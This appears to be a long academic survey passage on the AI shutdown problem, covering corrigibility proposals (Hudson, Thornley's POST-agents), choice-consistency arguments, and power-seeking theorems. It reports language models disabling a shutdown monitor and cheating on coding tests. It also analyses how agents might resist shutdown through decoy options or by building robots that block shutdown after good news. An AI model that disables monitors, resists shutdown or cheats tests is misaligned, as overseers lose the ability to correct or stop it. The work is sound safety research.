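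In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) first adds an option to the agent's menu that lets it refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without losing anything. The agent then has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid an update in another way. Hudson next gives the agent a new goal, which scores each action by what it would have achieved under the old goal if the agent had refused all updates, plus a small bonus if the agent in fact accepts them. Suppose that, with updates refused, going straight to a target is worth 10 under the old goal and taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent gets its highest score, 10.1, by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown.

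This depends on refusal taking few points off the agent's score. If a shutdown request were certain and refusing it took off 2 points, going straight there would score only 8.1, and the detour, which prevents the request, would score 9.1. Hudson also notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage preventing updates when doing so loses no points, so disrupting them has to lower the score at least slightly. He adds a penalty for any action that creates a successor agent without the same property. He assumes that the set of such actions is known, but identifying them is the difficult part in a case like the building site.

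Hudson tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When he instructed them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73 per cent of runs. With the transformed goal, they did so in 1 per cent, although they still cheated about as often. He expects training on the transformed goal to be more robust than prompting, but he has so far trained only small gridworld agents on it.

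## Why proofs of safe behaviour also need consistent choice

An agent with a correcting term leaves its shutdown button alone because it values a press exactly as much as no press. Thornley's POST-Agents Proposal of 2025 relies on gaps in the agent's preferences instead. It includes a proof that the agent will allow shutdown in almost every situation, and the last step depends on how the agent's choices between two options carry over to larger menus.

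### No preference about length

POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where length is the number of time steps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, and no improvement to either one, however large, creates a preference. Since preference is defined as reliable choice, such an agent that wants paperclips will pick at random between a short trajectory with one paperclip and a long trajectory with a million.

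If allowing and resisting shutdown were a choice between a short run and a long one, the agent would resist some of the time. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. If it gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent might accept a bet against that length at terrible odds. Resisting therefore makes early shutdown unlikely but not impossible, and all the agent's actions lead to lotteries with the same possible lengths and different probabilities.

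POST concerns trajectories, so the proof uses a condition called Negative Dominance to extend it to lotteries. Under this condition, if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y. When the two lotteries have no trajectory length in common, POST rules out any such pair of trajectories, so the agent lacks a preference between the lotteries too.

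### Paying to change the odds

The next condition is called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Thornley illustrates it with an ice cream shop where a spin of a wheel decides your flavour. You have no preference between any of the flavours, and the seller offers to bias the wheel towards one of them for a dollar. You would decline, because you would be paying for a better chance of getting a flavour you don't prefer to the others.

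For the exact version, let X give lotteries X₁, …, Xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let Y give Y₁, …, Yₙ with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ. All the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. The agent prefers X to Y if:

- it lacks a preference between any two of X₁, …, Xₙ
- it weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ
- it strictly prefers at least one Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ

The sizes of the p's and q's make no difference.

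Let X₁ be what X gives if the agent runs for the shortest possible time, X₂ what it gives for the next shortest, and so on, and divide Y in the same way. These parts have different lengths, so the agent lacks a preference between them, and the condition applies. The result is Neutrality, which means that if X and Y have the same possible lengths, and X is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one, the agent reliably chooses X over Y. The agent therefore never accepts a worse outcome at one length, with no improvement at any other, merely to change how long it is likely to run.

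This step assumes some consistency between menus. The agent chooses randomly between lengths in one set of menus and refuses to pay in another. Thornley defends the link by imagining a customer who is happy to spin the wheel on Monday, when he could just name a flavour, but bribes the seller on Tuesday, when he has to use the wheel. Thornley considers this incompatible with competent agency. He also expects training to remove such behaviour, because users would object to an agent that spent their money to get a particular one of two identical cups of coffee. These are reasons to expect the link in a useful agent, but alpha does not imply it. Like Better Chances for pairs, the link connects menus that may have no options in common.

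### The paperclip example

Suppose engineers try to give an agent good goals, but it ends up caring only about paperclips. People want to shut it down after one step. If it resists, it loses a paperclip in the first step but will probably get a second step, in which it can make two more.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after one step | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 |
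| Shutdown after two steps | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 |
| Expected paperclips | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A neutral agent compares the options one row at a time. Allow gives 1 paperclip in the first row, where Resist gives 0, and 3 in the second, where Resist gives 2, so the agent reliably allows shutdown. Resist has the higher expected total only because it makes a long run more likely, and the neutral agent disregards that difference in probability.

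### From two options to many

Neutrality covers only choices between two options, and an agent that can resist shutdown will usually have several ways to do it. Thornley extends the result to these larger choices with his Maximality condition, which says that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and that it picks at random among the remaining options.

If preferences are defined as choices from pairs, Maximality is the non-dominance rule, so an agent that meets it on every menu satisfies both alpha and gamma. Of these two conditions, the safety proof needs only alpha. It also needs an assumption that Thornley calls Resisting Shutdown is Costly, which says that for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing it that has the same possible lengths and is at least as good at every length and better at one.

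Let M be any menu of which this is true.

1. Take any way of resisting, R, in M. By assumption, M also contains a suitable A.
2. By Neutrality, the agent chooses only A from {A, R}.
3. If R were choosable from M, alpha would make it choosable from {A, R}, and it isn't. So R is not choosable from M.
4. This applies to every way of resisting in M. The agent has to choose something, so it allows shutdown.

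The proof uses neither beta nor gamma, so it also covers agents that no preference relation represents because they fail gamma. It needs only part of alpha. If an agent rejects a way of resisting shutdown when the only other option is a way of allowing it, the agent must also reject that way of resisting on every larger menu that contains both. The fact-finding agent whose only quirk concerned databases would meet this condition if it were otherwise neutral.

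### A third option that brings resistance back

Without alpha, step 3 fails, and an agent that is neutral in every pair can still resist. Add an option called Fumble to the paperclip example. It is a clumsy version of Resist, with the same chance of a second step, but in that step the agent is as likely to make one paperclip as two. These are the chances of making at least a given number of paperclips in total:

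| | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Resist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fumble | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |

By this measure Fumble is clearly worse than Resist, because Resist is at least as good in every column and better in one. Fumble isn't clearly worse than Allow, because it offers a better chance of at least two paperclips.

Suppose the agent behaves neutrally when it has two options. When it has more than two, it chooses the option that is clearly better than the most others and breaks ties neutrally. Resist is clearly better than Fumble, and neither Allow nor Fumble is clearly better than anything. So the agent chooses Allow from {Allow, Resist} and Resist from {Allow, Resist, Fumble}.

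Consumer researchers call an option like Fumble a decoy, meaning one that nobody would take but that makes a similar option look good. Every premise of the proof holds except alpha. The agent is neutral in all three pairs, and resisting is costly, since Allow beats both Resist and Fumble at each length. Someone who tested the agent only on pairs would conclude that it never resists.

The failure happens only if the agent changes how it compares options when the menu grows. If it kept comparing them length by length, anything worse than Resist would also be worse than Allow, because Allow beats Resist at both lengths. Comparing total paperclips makes the chance of a long run matter again, which Neutrality was supposed to prevent.

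Decoys would also be easy to find, since an agent that can do something well can usually do it badly. Adding a bad version of Allow, such as allowing shutdown and wasting the first paperclip, wouldn't restore the balance, because that option would be clearly worse than both Allow and Resist. Resist would still be ahead by two to one.

In the choice version of the First Theorem, alpha implied that an agent that prevented a button press in pairwise choices would also prevent it when all three actions were available. Here, if an agent allows shutdown in pairwise choices, alpha implies that it also does so on larger menus. Engineers who gave up alpha to escape the theorem's conclusion would therefore lose this guarantee too. They don't need to give it up for a POST-agent, because such an agent lacks the preference between running on and shutting down that the theorem assumes.

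### When resisting costs nothing

The proof doesn't apply where the agent gives up nothing by resisting shutdown, as in the First Theorem's shutdown-influencing states. Maximality implies that a POST-agent would pick at random among the three actions there, so it would sometimes prevent the shutdown button from being pressed.

Thornley thinks such situations are very rare in practice, though he discusses several exceptions. Resisting takes some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal.

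The paperclip agent could also resist shutdown by accident. It might build a factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. It would lose no paperclips by doing so, because no other plan would produce more. If there were several independent ways to shut the agent down, it would be unlikely to block them all by chance.

A harder exception arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose that resisting and surviving would show the agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step. Allow is still better if shutdown comes after one step (1 against 0), but Resist is now better if it comes after two (10 against 3), so Neutrality rules out neither option. Thornley replies that surviving after a weak attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would barely resist. In his example, a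 weak attempt raises the chance of a second step from 10 per cent, if the agent allows shutdown, to 10.01 per cent. He again needs Maximality, this time to infer that an agent that prefers the weak attempt to the strong one won't choose the strong one when Allow is also available. An agent that fails alpha might make the strong attempt.

POST-agents can also manage the news, as agents with a correcting term do. In one example, a money-making agent waits for a coin toss. After bad news, it will run for three steps and earn $2. After good news, it would earn $5 if it ran for three steps, but people will probably shut it down after two, when it has earned only $2. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only after good news. The robot would raise the agent's average earnings in three-step runs from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leave its earnings in two-step runs at $2,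 so a neutral agent builds it.

If the robot costs a dollar, building it lowers the averages to $2.33 and $1, so the agent doesn't build it. But if it costs 20 cents, building it would still raise the three-step average to about $3.13, and Neutrality alone would not rule it out. Thornley expects the cheapest robots to be built openly, because hiding them takes resources, so people could notice and step in.

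### What neutrality costs

Neutrality leaves many ordinary decisions open. An investment that pays nothing now and $3 at the next step is worse than taking $1 now if shutdown comes first, and better if it doesn't. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up each option's expected utility for every length of time it might run and chooses the option with the highest sum. Investing scores 0 + 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests. It behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect how long it will run.

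Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. In his example, an agent collects coins on a small grid for two steps, and can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. An agent trained by Cullen and colleagues' method picks at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long game offers. If the short game were worth 1 coin and the long one 101, an agent that split its choices evenly would average 51. It would still get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, which compares the agent only with the best performance possible at the length it chose. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know this measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

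Thornley's paper predates this objection but contains a partial reply to it. The agent randomises in the grid because it can choose for certain how long it runs. Outside such environments, it chooses between lotteries with the same possible lengths, so it doesn't randomise between a good plan and a poor one. It also still guards against some things that might stop it working. If shutdown means receiving a particular signal, a collision with a car doesn't count as shutdown, so a neutral robot will still wait for a gap in the traffic.

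The remaining loss is that the agent won't give anything up to avoid being shut down, even when its users would want it to. One of Thornley's own examples shows how large this loss can be. An agent can earn its user $1 by honest work, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown afterwards, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. Work is worth about $100 on average and theft about $3. A neutral agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is then shut down. Alpha then implies that the agent will never choose honest work from a larger menu that also includes theft.

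Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he will be richer for not paying, whether or not he goes to jail. In a similar case that Thornley discusses, a driver refuses to pay for protection and comes back to a smashed windscreen. The driver has made a mistake, because he would rather have paid and kept his windscreen intact. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. But its users do have that preference, and they bear the loss.

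Thornley accepts that this recklessness is a disadvantage. His main answer is that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to count theft against an option, after which it chooses to work. This is a good answer for mistakes that people notice in time and can undo, but a weaker one for an act that does serious damage before anyone can shut the agent down. Whether POST is worth this disadvantage also depends on how likely agents would be to resist shutdown without it, and Thorstad thinks the case for expecting resistance is still incomplete.

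## Whether redescribing the options restores a preference relation

No preference relation represents an agent that chooses only x from {x, y} and only y from {x, y, z}. This assumes that x and y are the same options on both menus. If having x when z is available is different from having x when z is unavailable, the agent has not reversed any choice, and one ranking may fit its choices. The shutdown theorems might then apply to it.

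### What counts as the same option

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, set out Sen's argument with one of his own examples. A guest at a party takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple. If there had been two apples, he would have taken an apple. The argument has three steps:

1. If the options are pieces of fruit, the guest's choices violate alpha.
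2. Once we know that he thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind, his choices look sensible.
3. So whether alpha is a reasonable demand on his choices depends on what he cares about, and the choices alone do not settle that.

Sen concluded that the idea of internal consistency of choice is "essentially confused".

One reply is that such examples describe the options in too little detail. Taking the only apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and the guest cares about the difference. Likewise, "a slice when a larger one remained" differs from "the largest slice". These descriptions mention only facts about the tray or the cake, and the rule of manners goes into the guest's ranking. With the options described this way, alpha holds. Kalai and colleagues accept this reply for the cake and for diners who order the second-cheapest wine because they suspect the cheapest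 is undrinkable. But they agree with Sen that a model without such motives needs correcting even when the choices satisfy alpha.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn the reply into a general method. For each option, they sort the menus that contain it into groups, so that moving between menus in the same group makes no difference that matters to the agent. Each new option pairs an old option with one of its groups. They prove that redescribing the options this way can remove a violation of alpha but never create one.

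How much it removes depends on how many differences count. If none do, nothing changes. If all of them do, any behaviour fits a complete and transitive ranking. The agent that chooses x from two options and y from three shows why:

| Menu | Top tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x from two | y from two |
| x, y, z | y from three | x from three, z from three |

No redescribed option appears on more than one menu, so a ranking with every chosen option in the top tier and every rejected option in the bottom tier always fits the choices. But it can't predict choices from a new menu, because it doesn't rank any of that menu's options. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues put it, violating the consistency conditions becomes a logical impossibility, and the conditions stop being of interest.

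A useful redescription must count some differences between options and ignore others. Choosing which to count requires knowing what the agent cares about, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues think redescription supports Sen's argument. This seems right. Someone who observes a failure of alpha learns that either the agent's choices are inconsistent or the description of its options is wrong, but doesn't learn which. Starting from preferences, as Thornley does, doesn't avoid the problem, because one still has to specify what the preferences are about.

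Bhattacharyya and colleagues also discuss Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's proposal to treat options that a social norm forbids as unavailable. They object that people sometimes break norms. A guest who hasn't eaten a mango for five years, for example, might take the last one. If an agent has a norm against touching its shutdown button and nothing can outweigh that norm, Leave is its only remaining option. But if a large enough gain can outweigh the norm, it is an ordinary aversion, which Thornley worries might be too weak.

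### When the menu is only evidence

Some failures of alpha disappear in Thornley's framework without any redescription. Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish menus that supply information from menus that are part of the agent's standards. The diner who orders steak once he sees frog's legs on the menu cares about the quality of the steak, which can be described without mentioning the menu, whereas the guest's rule about the last fruit can't be stated without referring to the tray.

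The probabilities in Thornley's lotteries are the agent's own beliefs. If seeing frog's legs on the menu raises the diner's probability of a good steak from 50 to 90 per cent, ordering steak is a different lottery on each menu. His preferences between lotteries can stay the same, so he need not violate Option Set Independence. Similarly, an agent that finds its button within reach might infer that someone is testing it and that an attempt to prevent a press would probably fail. Prevent is then a different lottery for the agent, but the theorems still apply, with the new probabilities.

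The rule of taking the middle option is harder to deal with. The agent that follows it knows the chance of a press after each action. Adding an action changes which action is in the middle, but it need not change any of those chances.

### Trajectories that record the menu

Thornley's trajectories include past states and actions. He defines a shutdown-influencing state partly by the three actions available in it, so a state with only Leave and Prevent is a different state. Suppose every state likewise determines which actions are available in it.

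The agent can then never face the same two lotteries on two menus. The trajectories that might follow Leave and those that might follow Prevent all share the same history up to the current state, where they diverge. The agent can choose between the two lotteries only at that state, which has just one menu. Its behaviour therefore cannot violate Option Set Independence, because it cannot show that the agent prefers one lottery to the other on one menu but not on another.

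This depends on the agent choosing one action at a time, as it does in Thornley's framework. An agent that chose whole plans could face the same two plans before and after a third became unavailable, and might switch from one to the other.

Thornley gives Armstrong's correcting term as an example of a violation, but whether it is one depends on how the options are described. In the library case, an agent with this term preferred staying at home to reading the small collection on one day, and had the opposite preference on another day, when the large collection was also open. If the trajectory records which collections were open, the agent was comparing different lotteries on the two days, so there was no violation. Thornley's example therefore requires a coarser description than his definition of a trajectory gives when states determine which options are available.

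A trajectory that passes through a state with two available actions cannot be an option in a state with three, so the agent could never face a menu that offers it there. One could insist that the condition also covers such hypothetical menus, since Thornley states it for every option set, but the agent's behaviour would be no evidence of its preferences over them.

### Which condition fails instead

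The agent that takes the middle option chooses Leave when all three actions are available, and Prevent when Cause is unavailable. If this agent automatically satisfies Option Set Independence, what does the First Theorem imply about it?

The answer depends on whether reliable choice shows a preference. Thornley's theorems don't assume that it does. So the agent might have no preference between running on (U) and shutting down (P) in states with three actions, and take Leave there out of habit. It might still prefer U to P in states with two actions. These preferences can meet all six conditions, because trajectories through different states count as different. The theorem then gives no prediction for the three-action states, since it assumes a preference between U and P.

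If reliable choice does show a preference, as in the POST-agency proposal, the agent prefers Leave to both Prevent and Cause. As before, let the chance of a press be 10 per cent after Prevent, 50 per cent after Leave and 90 per cent after Cause. Suppose the agent is indifferent to which action it took, and Transitivity and Thornley's condition on indifference-shifted lotteries hold. We can then treat the three actions as mixtures of the same U and P.

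- The agent prefers a 50 per cent chance of P to a 10 per cent chance. By Better Chances, it prefers P to U.
- It prefers a 50 per cent chance of P to a 90 per cent chance. By Better Chances, it prefers U to P.

The agent can't do both, so it must violate at least one of the conditions used here. There are two natural explanations. It may prefer a middling chance of a button press to a high or low one, which violates Better Chances, or it may dislike interfering with the button, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

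The agent's choice of Leave fits both explanations. No choice could test either condition separately, although choices in a shutdown-influencing state can conflict with the conditions taken together. Better Chances compares two mixtures of the same lotteries, but trajectories record actions, so Prevent and Leave never share a trajectory. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation compares trajectories that differ only in the action. To choose directly between two of these, the agent would need two actions that were certain to lead to the same later events, but the actions in a shutdown-influencing state always differ in the chance of a press.

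When Cause is removed, this agent switches from Leave to Prevent, whereas an agent that simply disliked interfering would still choose Leave. The switch is evidence against a dislike of interfering only if the agent's attitude to interfering is the same in both states, and it need not be the same if every difference between states counts.

A more selective description of the options makes the agent predictable again. For rules that take the median, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest treating an option as the same on two menus if it is the median of both. A single ranking that places median options above all others then fits the agent's choices. This ranking also predicts that the agent will take Prevent once it has a stronger method of prevention and has lost Cause.

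Redescribing the options does not make the First Theorem apply. The proof requires the agent to be indifferent between being shut down after Leave and being shut down after Prevent. Under the new description, these outcomes also differ in whether the agent took the middle option, which the agent cares about. One could say that the agent therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, or that the condition doesn't apply because the trajectories differ in more than the action.

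Redescribing the options also stops the Second and Third Theorems from constraining behaviour, for a similar reason. Both theorems combine comparisons that share a trajectory. In the choice version of the Second Theorem, the agent took only the better of two short runs, but was willing to take either option when offered a long run and one of the short runs. If trajectories record the menu, the same short run counts as a different trajectory in each pair, so a complete and transitive ranking can fit all three choices. To apply the theorem, an observer has to argue that the agent doesn't care which other runs were available. This is a reasonable assumption for an agent that only wants to discover facts, but its choices don't prove it.

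### A different ranking for each menu

One can also keep the options as they are and let the ranking change. Kalai and colleagues study agents that choose exactly one option from every menu. They say that a list of rankings explains the choices if the option chosen from each menu is the best available according to at least one ranking on the list.

They prove that N options never require more than N − 1 rankings. Take any option b that the agent doesn't choose from the full list, and for every other option a, write a ranking with a first and b second. There are two cases:

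- If the agent chooses some a other than b from a menu, the ranking with a first explains the choice.
- If it chooses b, the menu isn't the full list, so some option is missing. In the ranking that puts the missing option first, b is the best available.

Two rankings can therefore fit any choices an agent might make among Prevent, Leave and Cause, so finding two that fit shows nothing about the agent. For the agent that takes the middle option, a ranking of Prevent above Leave above Cause fits its choices from pairs, and a ranking with Leave first fits its choice from the full menu.

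A short list of rankings is more informative when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues show that, as the number of options N grows, the share of choice functions that need all N − 1 rankings approaches 100 per cent. But the number of rankings is a poor measure of how simple a rule is. They find that choosing the median from every odd-sized menu drawn from N options takes more than N − 6√N rankings and at most N − √N + 1. For 10,000 options, that is between 9,401 and 9,901. An agent that also takes the lower middle option from even-sized menus needs at least as many. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a chooser trying to balance two fixed, opposed aims on every menu may be a better explanation of the median rule.

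They also note that the group of menus on which the agent uses a given ranking from one of these lists works like a state of the world. Adding that state to the description of the options gives a single ranking again.

#### The First Theorem within one menu

The rankings that Kalai and colleagues use cover only options that can appear on a menu, but the First Theorem also involves lotteries that none of the agent's actions gives. So suppose the agent has a separate preference relation for each menu, and each relation covers all lotteries, including unavailable ones. Let M be the menu of Prevent, Leave and Cause, and let U and P be the lotteries that follow Leave. Suppose the agent's preferences on M meet all of the theorem's conditions except Option Set Independence, and that it prefers U to P on M.

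1. By Better Chances, on M it prefers 0.9U + 0.1P to the Leave lottery, which is 0.5U + 0.5P.
2. On M it is indifferent between 0.9U + 0.1P and the Prevent lottery, because they differ only in the recorded action.
3. By Transitivity, on M it prefers Prevent to Leave. The same steps with 0.1U + 0.9P show that it prefers Prevent to Cause.
4. It never takes an action when it prefers another available one, so it takes Prevent.

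Every preference in this argument belongs to M, so the argument doesn't need Option Set Independence. An agent whose preferences change from menu to menu can still fall under the First Theorem.

The theorem is true of such agents, but it is difficult to find out whether an agent has the starting preference, for U over P on M. Without Option Set Independence, engineers can't infer this from a choice between running on and shutting down, because that would be a different menu. They need other evidence of how the agent compares two outcomes while its options are three actions, perhaps from examining its internal workings or asking it.

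The Second Theorem also holds within one menu, but the pairs of short and long runs between which the fact-finding agent lacks a preference can differ from menu to menu. An agent that never showed a preference about length when choosing between two runs could still have many such preferences about pairs it wasn't offered.

In a shutdown-influencing state, preferences about outcomes that aren't on offer do matter, because Better Chances links them to the agent's actions. To have no reason to interfere in any such state, an agent with complete preferences must be indifferent between U and P in each one. Its preferences would have to change from state to state to maintain that indifference, as they do under Armstrong's correcting term.

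### A request in the history

The contents of a trajectory also matter for Thorstad's objection to the First Theorem. He adds an earlier state in which a person may ask the agent to shut down, and the agent updates its beliefs before choosing among the three actions. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to.

A request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose that staying on is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, while shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 per cent, staying on is worth 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95. If a request raises that chance to 5 per cent, staying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. The agent then prefers to shut down, even if it doesn't mind interfering with buttons. This is compatible with the First Theorem, which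 implies that such an agent will choose Cause. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem forbids choosing Cause, but Thorstad's does not.

A request also becomes part of the history. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes might be indifferent between preventing and causing a press when nobody has asked for anything, but would not be after a request, because preventing the press would defy the person who asked. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation then fails. Including the request requires no change to Thornley's framework, since his trajectories already include past states. This redescription isn't empty, because the agent has an obvious reason to care about a request, unlike most differences between menus.

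A defender of the theorem could reply that the agent may act before anyone makes a request. A dog that always obeys the order to drop its food, for example, has a reason to stay out of earshot. Thorstad's own version of the problem requires the agent not to try to prevent requests, and by his account the agent may still be indifferent to interfering at that stage.

Thorstad's point about beliefs answers this for some agents. Suppose people ask the agent to shut down in 10 per cent of cases, including every case in which running on would end in catastrophe. If the agent allows the requests and complies, it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If it silences people and always runs on, it expects 4.95. So an agent that trusts people's warnings and cares about what they warn of has a reason to hear them. An agent that complies only out of respect and learns nothing from the request still has a reason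 to avoid being asked.

The other likely reply is that Thornley's doubts about training an aversion to manipulating the button also apply to training respect for requests. An agent that learned to obey plain requests might still not treat an ambiguous message as a request. Thorstad answers that engineers need to train the aversion to manipulating the button only if the agent would otherwise cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop. He considers this a much stronger assumption than that the agent sometimes fails to do what people want.

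He is right that Thornley's theorems don't establish the stronger assumption. But engineers who want to rely on an agent's respect for requests need evidence that the agent does respect them, including in situations unlike those in training. Adding the request to the history shows how such an agent could avoid the First Theorem's conclusion, but it doesn't provide that evidence.

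## Shutdown results that assume no preference relation

The theorems discussed so far connect an agent's choices on different menus, either through preferences or through conditions such as alpha. Other results hold the menu fixed and describe how the agent's choice changes when its target changes. They model the agent as a procedure that turns some setting into a choice, so they don't need a preference relation.

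*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves the main shutdown result that assumes no preference relation. Turner and colleagues had earlier shown that optimal agents stay alive under most reward functions. The 2022 paper drops the assumption that the agent is optimal.

### Retargeting an agent

In the simplest example, Pac-Man can go one way and be killed by a ghost, or go the other way and get either a cherry or an apple. A decision function f(X | θ) gives the probability that the agent's outcome is in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter can be anything that steers the agent, such as a list of values for the three outcomes. Permuting it means assigning the same values to the outcomes in a different order. The orbit of a parameter is the set of all lists that permuting it can produce, and it contains six lists when the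 three values all differ.

Suppose the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Pac-Man takes the most valuable outcome, so it chooses the ghost and dies. If the ghost and the cherry swap values, it takes the cherry, and if the ghost and the apple swap values, it takes the apple. The same two swaps also save it when the apple is worth 5 and the cherry 0. Pac-Man therefore dies under two of the six ways to assign these values and survives under the other four.

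In general, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving. A decision function is retargetable from A to B by n permutations if:

- each permutation turns every parameter that makes A likelier than B into one that makes B likelier than A
- the new parameters are among those the agent could have
- different permutations never produce the same new parameter

The theorem is that, in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B over A as favour A over B. The proof matches each parameter that favours A with n parameters that favour B, without counting any parameter twice. It uses only one menu, so it does not rely on alpha, beta or gamma.

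Not every procedure is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli's "stubborn" agent always goes to the ghost, and no change to its parameter can redirect it.

### Which procedures the theorem covers

The theorem applies to expected utility maximisers, but Turner and Tadepalli prove that it also applies to:

- minimisers, which take the option with the lowest expected utility
- Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose at random, with odds that grow exponentially with expected utility
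- agents that draw several options at random and take the best of them
- satisficers, which choose at random among the options that reach a fixed threshold
- quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options, such as the best half

More generally, the result applies to any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options. The set of options B must contain n copies of the set A. Roughly, this means that there are n different swaps of outcomes, each of which turns the options in A into options in B and leaves the menu as a whole unchanged.

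The theorem counts only strict differences in probability, so it can hold even when the tendency to survive is weak. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. With a threshold of 3, a satisficing Pac-Man always survives under the two that make the ghost worth 0, and is equally likely to die or survive under the other four. None of the six makes death more likely than survival, so the theorem holds.

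One of these procedures makes choices that no preference relation represents. A quantilizer that draws from the best half violates alpha, because it may take the second-best of four options but always takes the best when only the best two remain.

### An agent that takes the second-best outcome

The agent that always takes the second-best option fails both alpha and gamma. If its four outcomes are shutdown, a, b and c, with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, it takes the outcome with the value 3. The table starts from an assignment of values that leads to shutdown and shows what happens when shutdown swaps values with each of the other outcomes.

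| | Shutdown | a | b | c | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| Swap with a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | a |
| Swap with b | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | b |
| Swap with c | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | c |

The agent is therefore retargetable by three permutations. The four values can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown is worth 3 in six of them, so the agent chooses shutdown in 6 cases and avoids it in 18, which is the three-to-one ratio that the theorem guarantees. An agent that always took the best outcome would also avoid shutdown in 18 cases. Thornley's theorems don't apply to the second-best chooser because it violates alpha, but the violation doesn't change this count.

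The count depends on the agent facing all four outcomes at once. Suppose it first decides whether to shut down and, if it stays on, then chooses among a, b and c. It predicts that it will take the second-best of those three, so it values staying on as much as that outcome. The first choice has only two options, so the second-best is the worse one.

- If shutdown is worth 1 or 2, staying on is worth 3, so the agent shuts down.
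- If shutdown is worth 3 or 4, staying on is worth 2, so the agent stays on.

In the two-stage version, the agent shuts down in 12 of the 24 cases. An agent that took the best outcome would shut down in 6 cases in either version. The general theorem doesn't cover the two-stage version, because the choice depends on the stage at which each outcome is available as well as on the outcomes' values.

The count also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. It treats shutdown as one outcome and running on as three, but Thornley's fact-finding agent has six short trajectories and six long ones. If one permutes values over those twelve trajectories, the best is short in half of the permutations and long in the other half, and the same is true of the second-best, so a majority no longer favours avoiding shutdown.

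#### The button

Choosing an outcome directly is different from interfering with a button. In a shutdown-influencing state, let running on be worth u and shutting down be worth p. With the same chances of a press as in the earlier examples, the actions are worth:

- Prevent: 0.9u + 0.1p
- Leave: 0.5u + 0.5p
- Cause: 0.1u + 0.9p

Unless u and p are equal, Leave is always second-best. So the agent that avoids shutdown in 18 of 24 direct choices never touches the button when it has all three actions. The general theorem doesn't predict whether an agent will interfere here. Swapping u and p exchanges Prevent and Cause but doesn't change Leave, so neither way of interfering is a copy of leaving the button alone.

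The theorem also doesn't show what an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. Thornley's Third Theorem is about such sacrifices, but a count of parameters doesn't measure them. An agent may choose *a* when doing so requires no sacrifice and still refuse to give up anything for it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves a broader limit of this kind. It considers goals, such as power, that would help an agent whatever else it wanted, and shows that no such goal ranks every pair of options an agent might face. Where two options are unranked, knowing that agents tend to seek power doesn't help predict what they will do. The paper argues that the tendency is more predictive when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

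### From parameter settings to trained agents

Eighteen out of 24 is a share of parameter settings. It would be a probability only if every setting were equally likely, and engineers don't choose settings at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. One can permute a good reward function into many bad ones, but that doesn't show which ones designers will use. Choosing a good one may be hard, but that needs a separate argument. He adds that results about avoiding shutdown fall far short of showing that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

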